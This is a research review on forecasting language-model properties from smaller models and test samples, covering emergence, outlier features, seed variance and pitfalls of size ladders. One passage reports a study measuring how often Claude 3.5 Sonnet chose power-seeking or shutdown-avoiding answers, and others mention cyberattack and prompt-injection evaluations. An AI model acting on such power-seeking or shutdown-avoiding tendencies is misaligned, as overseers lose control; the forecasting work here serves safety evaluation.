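Some failures are too rare to appear in a test at any model size. A model might pass 1,000 test queries and still fail once in 100,000, which would happen often in a widely used product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated over the number of queries instead of model size. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the model's first response is fine. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

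−log Q(n) = c · n^(−γ)

They fitted c and γ to the ten riskiest test queries. As an invented example, suppose Q is 1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 5% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log Q falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Applying that factor for two more tenfold increases in the number of queries brings −log Q to 1.27, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 28%.

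A no-change forecast would assume that the riskiest query in later use is no worse than the riskiest test query, which is almost certain to be too low. If 1,000 test queries and 90,000 later ones come from the same source, the riskiest overall will be a later one about 99% of the time (author's own calculation). Jones and colleagues therefore compared their method with a more demanding baseline, a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries.

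In one experiment, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the preceding instructions. They used up to 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among as many as 90,000 sets. Their method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. The advantage was smaller when no test instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a warning would be most valuable. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the curve. When they averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

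The gap was much wider in forecasts of how often such instructions would occur. The new method's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal curve's by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is still a large error, but a forecast that close can distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that may never happen.

These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which may not be true once users adapt to a model or attackers start to probe it. They also apply only to the model tested. To forecast the same risk for a larger model, a developer would have to estimate c and γ for several smaller models and extrapolate both, which would add errors from extrapolating across sizes to those from extrapolating across queries.

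## What does emergence do to both kinds of forecast?

Emergence means that a property is absent or flat in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. When the property is flat across the small models, a fitted trend and a no-change forecast give almost the same prediction. Both then miss a later jump, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

Suppose a developer tests how often its models complete a certain cyberattack, and the success rates are 0.4% for a 1B model, 0.6% for a 4B model and 0.5% for a 16B model. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of size forecasts 0.6% for a 64B model, and assuming no change gives 0.5%. If the 64B model succeeds 40% of the time, the forecasts miss by 39.4 and 39.5 percentage points, so the trend's skill is 0.003.

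One jump can also dominate the score for a whole set of forecasts. In the earlier example of three probes, the trend forecast had a skill of 0.69. Adding the cyberattack forecasts to the same average, as misses of 0.394 and 0.395, cuts its skill to 0.10, even though the probe forecasts haven't changed. It therefore makes sense to report jumps separately.

When small models' scores are flat, extrapolating a fitted curve and assuming no change give similar forecasts only if the curve's shape is fairly constrained. Scores near zero barely limit how steeply an S-shaped curve will rise later. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) fitted such a curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve forecast a score of nearly 100% for the 32B model, which scored 12%. The larger of the two fitted models scored 0.7%, so assuming no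 change would have missed by about 11 points instead of 88.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to these jumps in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical plot, in which models score no better than chance up to a certain size and then do much better. Many researchers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities.

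Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a correct answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

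If the last four rows are successive models, accuracy per token rises by 0.05 each time, while the chance of a correct answer rises by a larger amount at each step. A line fitted to the first three models' per-token accuracy forecasts 0.95 for the fourth, which converts to a 0.60 chance of a correct answer, the true value. A line fitted directly to the first three models' chances of a correct answer forecasts 0.46, and assuming no change gives 0.35. A still smaller model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

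This argument has held up as a warning about metrics, but it doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score, a squared error in the predicted probabilities. Both metrics are continuous, yet they began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities could be genuine.

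The evidence as of 2026 is mixed. A jump in a score may be only a product of the scoring rule, so the first step is to check a continuous measure, but some jumps appear there too. Du and colleagues tie an ability to a level of loss instead of a number of parameters, so a forecaster needs to know the loss at which the ability appears. Forecasters can predict loss well from trends, so once some model has crossed that threshold, they can estimate when others will. Before any model has crossed it, nobody knows where the threshold is.

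### Outlier features at 6.7B

The best-known jump inside models concerns a few very large activations. Most of a model's activations lie between about −3.5 and 3.5. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) defines outlier features as positions in the activation list that reach a magnitude of at least 6 across at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the tokens. Even a 13B model had only seven, but setting them to zero made its predictions far worse, while doing the same to seven random positions had little effect.

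The outliers reduce precision when engineers store activations as 8-bit integers to save memory, a step called quantization. The simplest method scales all the values so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds each one to a whole number. If the largest value is 60, the ordinary activations between −3.5 and 3.5 are rounded to only 15 different whole numbers, instead of the 255 available without outliers.

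Dettmers and colleagues reported that outliers suddenly spread to every layer as models grew from 6B to 6.7B parameters. But the 6B model was GPT-J, and the 6.7B model came from a different developer's family, trained with Meta's Fairseq software. Within the Fairseq family, the jump occurred somewhere between 2.7B and 6.7B. The next table shows forecasts for the 6.7B model from the three smaller Fairseq models (125M, 1.3B and 2.7B). The trend is a straight line against the logarithm of size, fitted for this report to the published values.

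| Outlier features in the 6.7B model | No change | Trend | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 5 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Layers affected | 52% | 70% | 100% |
| Tokens affected | 18% | 33% | 75% |
| Typical magnitude of the most common one | 16 | 16 | 40 |

Both methods would have forecast the number of features fairly well but badly underestimated how large and widespread they were. The trend forecast is closer on the share of layers and tokens, but it would have missed the rise in magnitude, because magnitudes had been falling with size. For the next model, at 13B, the no-change forecast is closer on tokens and magnitude. It gives 75% of tokens and a magnitude of 40, while a line through all four smaller models gives 63% and 31. The measured values were 73% and 58. This matches the pattern described earlier for structural breaks, in which the no-change forecast catches up sooner.

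The figures from Dettmers and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that the jump might be foreseeable from perplexity (a measure of loss). They suggested this because the spread of outliers looked smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size. An exponential curve fitted to the eight models with higher perplexity than the 6.7B model forecasts that outliers will affect 60% of the 6.7B model's layers. GPT-J, the closest of the eight, already had 62%, so the curve would have been no better than assuming no change.

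The jump isn't inevitable, either. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6B models that differed only in a few training settings and measured how much accuracy each lost when rounded to 8 bits. Raising weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the loss of accuracy from 1.36% to 0.09%. Training in the number format bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes than the older fp16, also helped. With the best settings, a 52B model lost almost no accuracy, while Meta's OPT-66B had lost about 42% on similar tests. Someone who had measured only their 410M model and assumed no change would have been right about the 52B model, which is more than 100 times as large.

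Model size and training length can still matter under ordinary settings. *S2D* (2026) found that outliers in a series of vision models became more severe with more pretraining. But *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) showed that redesigning the layers of a 7B language model kept outliers small without increasing its loss. The 6.7B threshold therefore depends on how the models are designed and trained.

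Ahmadian and colleagues also found that the number of outlier features did not reliably predict how much accuracy a model lost with 8-bit storage. None of their models had activations large enough to meet the original definition of an outlier feature, and counts based on looser definitions did not clearly track the loss either. A forecaster could have predicted the count correctly and still been wrong about whether 8-bit storage would work.

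### A smooth average of many jumps

Jumps in particular abilities are compatible with a smooth power law for loss. In their quantization model, whose name has nothing to do with 8-bit storage, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. Each is either learned or not. The k-th most useful one helps on a share of the text proportional to

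k^(−(α+1))

If a network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining ones add loss proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−α). Each ability appears in one jump, but the average over thousands of them is smooth.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks solved each subtask almost completely or not at all, but the total loss still fell along a power law. In the Pythia models, the loss dropped at a single model size for only some tokens. For most tokens it fell at several sizes, perhaps because predicting them draws on many skills.

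If the model is right, how often a skill is useful for predicting text helps to predict when the skill will appear. With Pythia's exponent of 0.083, a skill that is useful a tenth as often should need a model about 8 times as large, since 10^(1/1.083) is 8.4. This forecast is more specific than any that a flat trend or an assumption of no change can give. It assumes that all skills need equal capacity and that networks learn them in order of usefulness, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. It also depends on knowing how often a skill is useful, which is hard to estimate for a skill like planning a cyberattack.

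### The same jump at different sizes

Most ladders contain one model of each size, so the size at which a jump appears can depend partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks solving the task well and others failing. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

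Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. The two groups were still distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. All copies of the 1.5B model learned the format on the same mixture. Partially resetting a model takes less compute than pretraining it from scratch, but the spread between complete training runs could be larger or smaller.

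*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used complete training runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. On a task that required repeating a sequence, every model with 160M parameters or more succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. Successful models acquired the ability abruptly and at different points in training, usually earlier in larger models. At the same moment, several attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Copying those attention patterns into the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. The patterns are therefore a plausible cause of the jump, but they give little early warning because they appear together with the ability.

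Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% at four successive model sizes, and that successful models score 90 and failures score 0. The average scores are then 9, 27, 45 and 63, so a straight line through the first three predicts the fourth exactly. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing zeros at the first three sizes. Extrapolating and assuming no change would then both forecast zero for the fourth model, which has a 70% chance of scoring 90.

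Training several small models per size would show how the success rate changes with size, but not how one large, expensive training run will turn out. For that run, a forecast of "70% chance of 90, 30% chance of 0" is more useful than the average of 63, because no model in this example scores 63.

### Reversals and broken power laws

Some scores get worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. Extrapolating a trend can predict a steady decline, but some declines reverse. In 2023, Jason Wei and colleagues tested larger models on eleven tasks chosen for inverse scaling and found that performance on six of them fell and then recovered. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues list such reversals, along with emergence, among the reasons benchmark scores are hard to predict. They note that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove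 it.

At a turning point, assuming no change is more accurate than extending the trend. If the trend forecasts a further change of b and the value instead moves back by r, extending the trend gives an error of b + r, while assuming no change gives an error of only r. In Dettmers and colleagues' measurements of one common 8-bit method, perplexity fell from 35.8 at 125M parameters to 16.8, 15.0 and then 14.1 at 6.7B, but rose to 16.5 at 13B. Assuming no change from the 6.7B model gives an error of 2.4, and any forecast of further improvement gives a larger one.

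Some U shapes may be another effect of random seeds. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, while average accuracy among successful runs kept rising. The dips came from changes in how often training succeeded.

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that can describe both bends and reversals, the broken neural scaling law. With one break it is

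y = a + b · N^(−c₀) · (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here d is the size at which the break occurs, f sets how gradual the break is and c₁ is the change in slope. For models much smaller than d, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and y follows an ordinary power law whose floor is a. For models much larger than d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. Each additional factor of this kind adds another break.

The formula fits a wide range of curves, but it can't reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Suppose f = 0.2 and c₁ = 1. For a model a quarter of the size at which the break occurs, the last factor is 0.9998, and no ladder could detect that 0.02% difference. For a model four times the size at the break, the factor is 0.25, so the part of y above the floor is a quarter of what the old law predicts. With one break, the formula also has six constants, and many ladders have fewer than six models.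 The formula is therefore most useful when the measured models already cover part of the bend.

### Ways to see a jump coming

The simplest precaution is to measure something that changes while the score of interest is still zero. When successes are rare, this can mean giving the model more attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, one try at each of 100 such problems will give a score of zero about 90% of the time. PassUntil, a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps sampling until the model succeeds, so it can distinguish one success in 1,000 from one in 500. It needs more samples as success becomes rarer.

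Loss on the correct answer is easier to measure. van Adrichem and colleagues used a two-step forecast like that of Bhagia and colleagues, predicting loss and then accuracy from loss, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Their models came from Delphi, a series ranging from 447M to 25B parameters. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The smaller models' results showed that loss was falling, but not how low it had to fall before correct answers began. Adding eleven stronger models from other families fixed the second step, but the forecasts were often still poor because the curve was so steep at that point that small errors in loss became large errors in accuracy.

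Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned small models on the task itself. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models, and using more training examples makes it appear in even smaller ones. They fitted a law to this shift and extended it back to models without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, they could in some cases predict emergence in models trained with up to four times the computing power. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, such a model is only twice as large, which is less than the average step between model sizes in Qwen2.5.

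Other model families can supply the missing part of the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected eight standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three combined scores, S, captured about 97% of the variation. They then assumed that

accuracy on a new task = σ(w·S + c), and S = θ · log C + ν within each family

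where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, C is computing power, and w and c are the same for all families. Families differ only in θ and ν, which describe how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. A curve that would have three to five points in one family now has dozens.

They fitted data from the weaker models to forecast the stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table shows their squared errors converted to typical misses, in percentage points.

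| Task | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released afterwards. The forecasts held up well, which is good evidence that many apparent jumps are steep but regular curves that earlier studies had measured at too few points. It is weaker evidence about models that don't exist yet, because the forecasts use the large model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, and a developer planning a new model would have to forecast those scores first. The method also needs some models that have begun to improve on the new task, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has shown.

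The most thorough test of 2026 comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who made the questions easier. They gave models part of a worked solution with the final answer removed, either the opening (truncation) or a random selection of its words (masking). In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each token. The amount of help is H, and the law they fitted is

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃))

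C is the logarithm of model size or computing power. F, L and A set the lowest and highest scores. A small model and a slightly larger one may both score zero without help, but score 20% and 30% when given half a solution. Such differences show how quickly ability grows with C. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, with help from the stronger model, was within 3 points of that score. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. All models below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, so a forecast of no change would have been about 24 or 25 points too low.

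Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21 points are the error of the S-shaped curve, which is easy to beat because it can go badly wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test a forecast of no change, but their published accuracies allow a partial check. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME and Qwen3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, one can make eleven forecasts of the largest model from at least two smaller ones. Assuming no change gives a median error of 7.8 points. The two sets of forecasts differ, but the comparison suggests that hints do improve on assuming no change, though by less than the headline figure implies.

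The method depends on careful measurement. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with one seed per size and 3.3 with three seeds for most sizes. When the target had more than ten times the computing power of the fitted models, using masking or truncation alone gave forecasts that were far off, one too low and the other too high. The hint must also draw on the model's own ability. When van Adrichem and colleagues supplied the correct answer a certain share of the time, every model that had scored zero got the same boost, and the forecasts were useless.

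All of these tests used questions with known solutions. For a cyberattack, a researcher could replay the first part of a successful attack and see whether the model finishes it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this method for agents in general but have not tried it on safety evaluations. It is less clear what would count as a partial solution for a tendency such as deception, where the concern is whether a model chooses to do something it may already be able to do.

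## What can make a size ladder misleading?

A curve fitted to a size ladder reflects everything that changed between the models, including their proportions, training data and later training. The measuring tool can also create a trend or hide one. Researchers often choose the curve, and sometimes which results to publish, after seeing the data. Some of these problems mainly hurt the trend forecast, and others the no-change forecast.

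### Uneven shapes

Developers enlarge a model by adding layers, widening its activation lists, or both, in varying proportions. For each Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei estimated how many labelled examples a truth probe needs for its error to fall halfway from the level of guessing to its lowest level.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Width | Half-way labels, CC++ probe | Half-way labels, last-token probe |
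|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 243 | 15 |

For the CC++ probe, which reads every layer, the number of labels more than doubles between the 3B model and the 7B model, which has fewer layers. A power law fitted to the three smallest models forecasts about 330 labels for the 7B model, too low by a factor of 6.4. Assuming no change gives 975, too low by a factor of 2.2. After adding the 7B model to the fit, the power law forecasts about 810 labels for the 14B model, close to the actual 846, while assuming no change gives 2,132. An irregular model therefore causes the most error in a trend forecast when it is the model being forecast, and in a no-change forecast when it is the latest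 model measured.

Depth only partly explains the CC++ count. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and nearly the same count. The count rose from 14B to 32B, where depth increased and width stayed the same. The last-token probe, which reads a single layer, shows no rise in either comparison.

A model's size matters more than its depth for the lowest error a probe can reach. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. Across the six tasks, the CC++ probe's error was about 30% lower on the larger model, as the fitted size laws predicted.

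### Different training

Pythia's models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B. Developers can instead increase the data in proportion to size, but then the larger models are trained on more text in total. No ladder can hold total tokens and tokens per parameter constant at the same time, so a trend applies only to a larger model whose developer follows the same rule for scaling data.

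Extra training can matter as much as extra size. Wu and Wei ran the last-token truth probe on copies of OLMo-3 saved during pretraining. The 7B model's error fell from 0.151 at the end of the first stage to 0.111 in the finished base model, and the 32B model's fell from 0.103 to 0.072. The error is 35% lower in the finished 32B model than in the finished 7B model. Comparing the finished 7B model with the 32B model at the end of its first stage would show a fall of only 7%, so assuming no change would look almost right.

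Some developers train their larger models on more text, but not in a fixed ratio to model size. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the 30B LLaMA-1 model was trained on more tokens than the smaller ones. A forecaster who fits a trend to such a ladder attributes the effect of the extra text to size, and will forecast too large a change if the next model is trained on no more text than the last.

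Some small models are also distilled, meaning that a developer trains them to match a larger model's predicted probabilities. Google distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but not the 27B model, according to its 2024 technical report. The training method therefore changes between the smaller models and the 27B model, which affects both a trend fitted to the smaller two and a no-change forecast from the 9B model. In Manek's test of evaluation awareness, the power law fitted to the two smaller models still came close to the 27B model's score. That test covers one property in one model family, and distillation could matter more for others.

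Later training creates a similar problem, as the last-token truth probe's errors on OLMo-3 show.

| Models compared | 7B error | 32B error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both base | 0.111 | 0.072 | 35% |
| Both post-trained | 0.096 | 0.062 | 35% |
| Base 7B, post-trained 32B | 0.111 | 0.062 | 44% |
| Post-trained 7B, base 32B | 0.096 | 0.072 | 25% |

Mixing training stages makes the trend too steep or too shallow and gives the no-change forecast the wrong starting level. Even the post-trained pair isn't perfectly matched, because the 7B model is Instruct and the 32B model is Think.

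Later training can change the direction of a trend in behaviour. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared general ability with safety scores, using rank correlations in which a positive value means that more capable models tend to be safer. On direct requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the correlation was −0.51 for base models and 0.08 for chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, it was −0.32 for base models and 0.18 for chat models. Someone who fitted a trend to the base models would therefore forecast that more capable chat models comply with more harmful requests, but chat models show almost no such pattern.

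Controlled ladders remove some of these differences.

| Ladder | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same text in the same order at every size | Uneven shapes, falling data per parameter, no safety training |
| OLMo-3 | Saved checkpoints and post-trained versions allow matched stages | Only two base sizes |
| Delphi | Three training runs at nearly every computing budget | One run at the largest budget, no later training |

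The OLMo-3 models can show whether a measurement changes with training stage, but they come in only two sizes, which is too few to test a trend on a held-out model. Pythia has enough sizes for that test, but only for pretrained models.

### Trends that come from the measurement

Wu and Wei's last-token truth probe worked best at a similar relative depth in every Qwen2.5 size, but the best layer number varied. In the 0.5B model it was layer 16, which is only a fifth of the way through the 72B model. The probe's accuracy was close to chance at the first layer of every model, so using layer 16 at every size could make truth look harder to read as models grow.

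Always reading the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by roughly 30% on both the 0.5B model and the 72B model, so the slope of a power law on logarithmic axes would hardly change. But a straight line fitted to the error itself would become steeper, because the increase was 0.084 on the 0.5B model and only 0.018 on the 72B model.

A sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of features can also make larger models look worse, as in the earlier Pythia example. This distorts both the forecast based on smaller models and the forecast of no change.

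Correcting for chance can reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues compared language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two models place the same items at similar distances from one another, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. For LLaMA-1 models from 7B to 30B, the rank correlation between this score and language-model size was 0.68, where 1 means that the score rises at every step.

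To measure how much similarity would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the pairs 500 times and recalculated the highest score each time. They set a threshold near the top of these results and corrected the original score for it. From 7B to 30B, the threshold rose by 0.033, while the original score rose by 0.014. After the correction, the score's correlation with model size became −0.85.

How researchers prepare the activations can have a similar effect. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, another family of language models, the correlation was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations and −1.00 when they did not. A trend forecast would extend whichever direction the method produced. The no-change forecast doesn't depend on that direction, but it also fails if the method changes before the next measurement.

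Shi and colleagues also found that the number of test items had a large effect. They measured the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model have in common. The typical share fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. A team that tested its larger models on more images could mistake this drop for an effect of model size.

### Floors, ceilings and general ability

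When small models can't do a task, extrapolating from their scores gives the same flat forecast as assuming no change. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints that let even small Delphi models solve some problems. When the hint was a worked solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% on GSM8K.

A test can also be too easy to show much change between model sizes. On the 14 public safety datasets, Wu and Wei's CC++ probes all reached an AUROC of at least 0.898 with the most labels available, so assuming no change will look accurate there.

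Mislabelled test examples can stop probe error from falling even when the probe keeps improving. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a probe with true error E has an expected measured error of

e + (1 − 2e) · E

Suppose e is 2% and the true error halves at each rung, from 0.08 to 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The measured errors are 0.097, 0.058, 0.039, 0.030 and 0.025. A power law fitted to the first four measured errors predicts 0.019 for the fifth, which is off by 0.006. Assuming no change predicts 0.030, which is slightly closer, off by 0.005. The trend in the activations has continued, but the test can no longer measure it properly.

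Many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues combined 14 ability benchmarks into one score for each model, then compared that score with safety benchmarks. The score explained 71% to 72% of the variation in the ability benchmark results and had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute.

| Safety benchmark | Models | Correlation with general ability |
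|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias when the text gives the answer) | Base | 0.90 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement, average) | Chat | 0.80 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (prompt injection) | Base | −0.13 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Chat | −0.86 |

A trend should forecast the direction of the ETHICS score well, but mainly because more capable models understand moral questions better. An accurate forecast of that score is therefore weak evidence that a trend can forecast whether a model will behave ethically. Trends may also do well on WMDP, because the larger model will probably know more that could help an attacker. For prompt injection, ability is a poor predictor of how models rank, so an average or a no-change forecast is a better starting point. To test for a safety trend separate from ability, a researcher could first predict each safety score from ability and then forecast the part that ability doesn't predict.

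A flat result can mean that the property doesn't change or that the tool can't detect the change. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuit method on small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. They confirmed by disabling components that six models used different parts for copying and recall, and the method detected the difference. Researchers who report no change with size could run a similar check on models of several sizes.

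### Choosing results and curves afterwards

Short ladders often look regular by chance. If a property has no trend with size, its values still have a one-in-three chance of rising or falling steadily across three models, and a one-in-twelve chance across four. A group that measured 30 unrelated properties on four models would expect two or three steady sequences by chance. If smooth curves are also more likely to be published, readers will overestimate how often trends hold. Longer ladders help, since a property with no trend would rise at every step across seven models only once in 5,040 times.

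Forecasts from small models may be unreliable even for loss, the easiest quantity to forecast. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. They also cite Pearce and Song, who found that small-scale experiments had caused disagreements between major scaling-law studies.

The choice of which cases to include can also affect a comparison. In their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues left out combinations of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. That excluded four of the eight combinations for models with later training, though an appendix covers them. The rule is reasonable for a study of abilities that appear with size, but it removes some cases where assuming no change is exactly right, because every score is zero.

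The choice of curve mainly makes the trend forecast look better than it is, because the no-change forecast has no formula to choose. Wu and Wei tried six formulas for the effect of more labels. On the truth task, the typical misses of the four one-constant formulas ranged from 0.017 to 0.065. Wu and Wei had good reason to keep the one they did, since it was the best of these four in nine of ten settings, but they chose it after measuring all ten.

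Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple formula can describe how every task changes with scale. They trained a neural network on results from publicly available models and used it to extend performance curves. It predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped formula. With this method, researchers don't have to choose a curve by eye, but they need many past curves to train the network.

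A stricter check is to hold out the largest model, which means fitting the formula to the smaller models and then forecasting the largest one's result. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes this check for Pythia-12B. The forecasts of how often Pythia-12B would solve problems were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its computing power. But a researcher who holds out an existing model may already have its result, and can try another formula if the first one fails.

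### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid that temptation by making the forecast before the larger model exists. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models of particle-physics data, fitting a scaling law to 136 combinations of computing budget and model size before training five larger models. All five losses were within 1% of the forecasts, although the largest model used 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit.

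Shi and colleagues preregistered many of their predictions, recording the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment. For Pythia, they did so before downloading any of the models. They published the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

| Prediction about the similarity score | Family | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for chance lowers the correlation with size by at least 0.10 | LLaMA-1 | Held (0.68 to −0.85) |
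| The same | Pythia | Failed (0.93 to 0.89) |
| Correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score keeps the correlation positive | LLaMA-1 | Failed (0.68 to −0.88) |
| Measurements of single models give the order of the chance thresholds | Pythia | Held in all 307 comparisons |

The correction had also removed most or all of the correlation in BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA, so three families gave reason to expect a similar drop in Pythia. Pythia differed because its original score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. The forecast of the thresholds was accurate because it used measurements of each Pythia model and didn't assume that families behave alike.

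Preregistration also prevented a doubtful test from being presented as a success. Shi and colleagues planned to forecast how the share of common neighbours changes with the number of images, and to compare their method with assuming no change. Their plan required the method to beat two simple baselines on artificial data first. Every version failed, so they did not run the main test and described the method as unvalidated. This check was hard to pass because in three of its four comparisons the artificial data closely matched the assumptions of one of the baselines.

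They still reported an informal comparison. For pairs of a vision model and a language model, their method was typically wrong by a factor of 2.86, while assuming no change was typically wrong by a factor of 2.26. Across all 29 pairs of models, though, their method with ten neighbours correctly classified every share as falling or staying flat, while assuming no change was right for only four. A method can therefore be better than assuming no change at forecasting the direction of a change but worse at forecasting its size.

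Shi and colleagues still made a judgement after recording their plan. Two versions of the Pythia analysis failed the planned agreement check because of tiny rounding errors, and they accepted the discrepancy after seeing the result. A useful plan for a size ladder would specify the models, how to count parameters, the rule for choosing a layer, the curve, and the unit held constant in the no-change forecast. This would remove much of the freedom to choose afterwards, but a distilled model or a mislabelled test set could still distort both forecasts.
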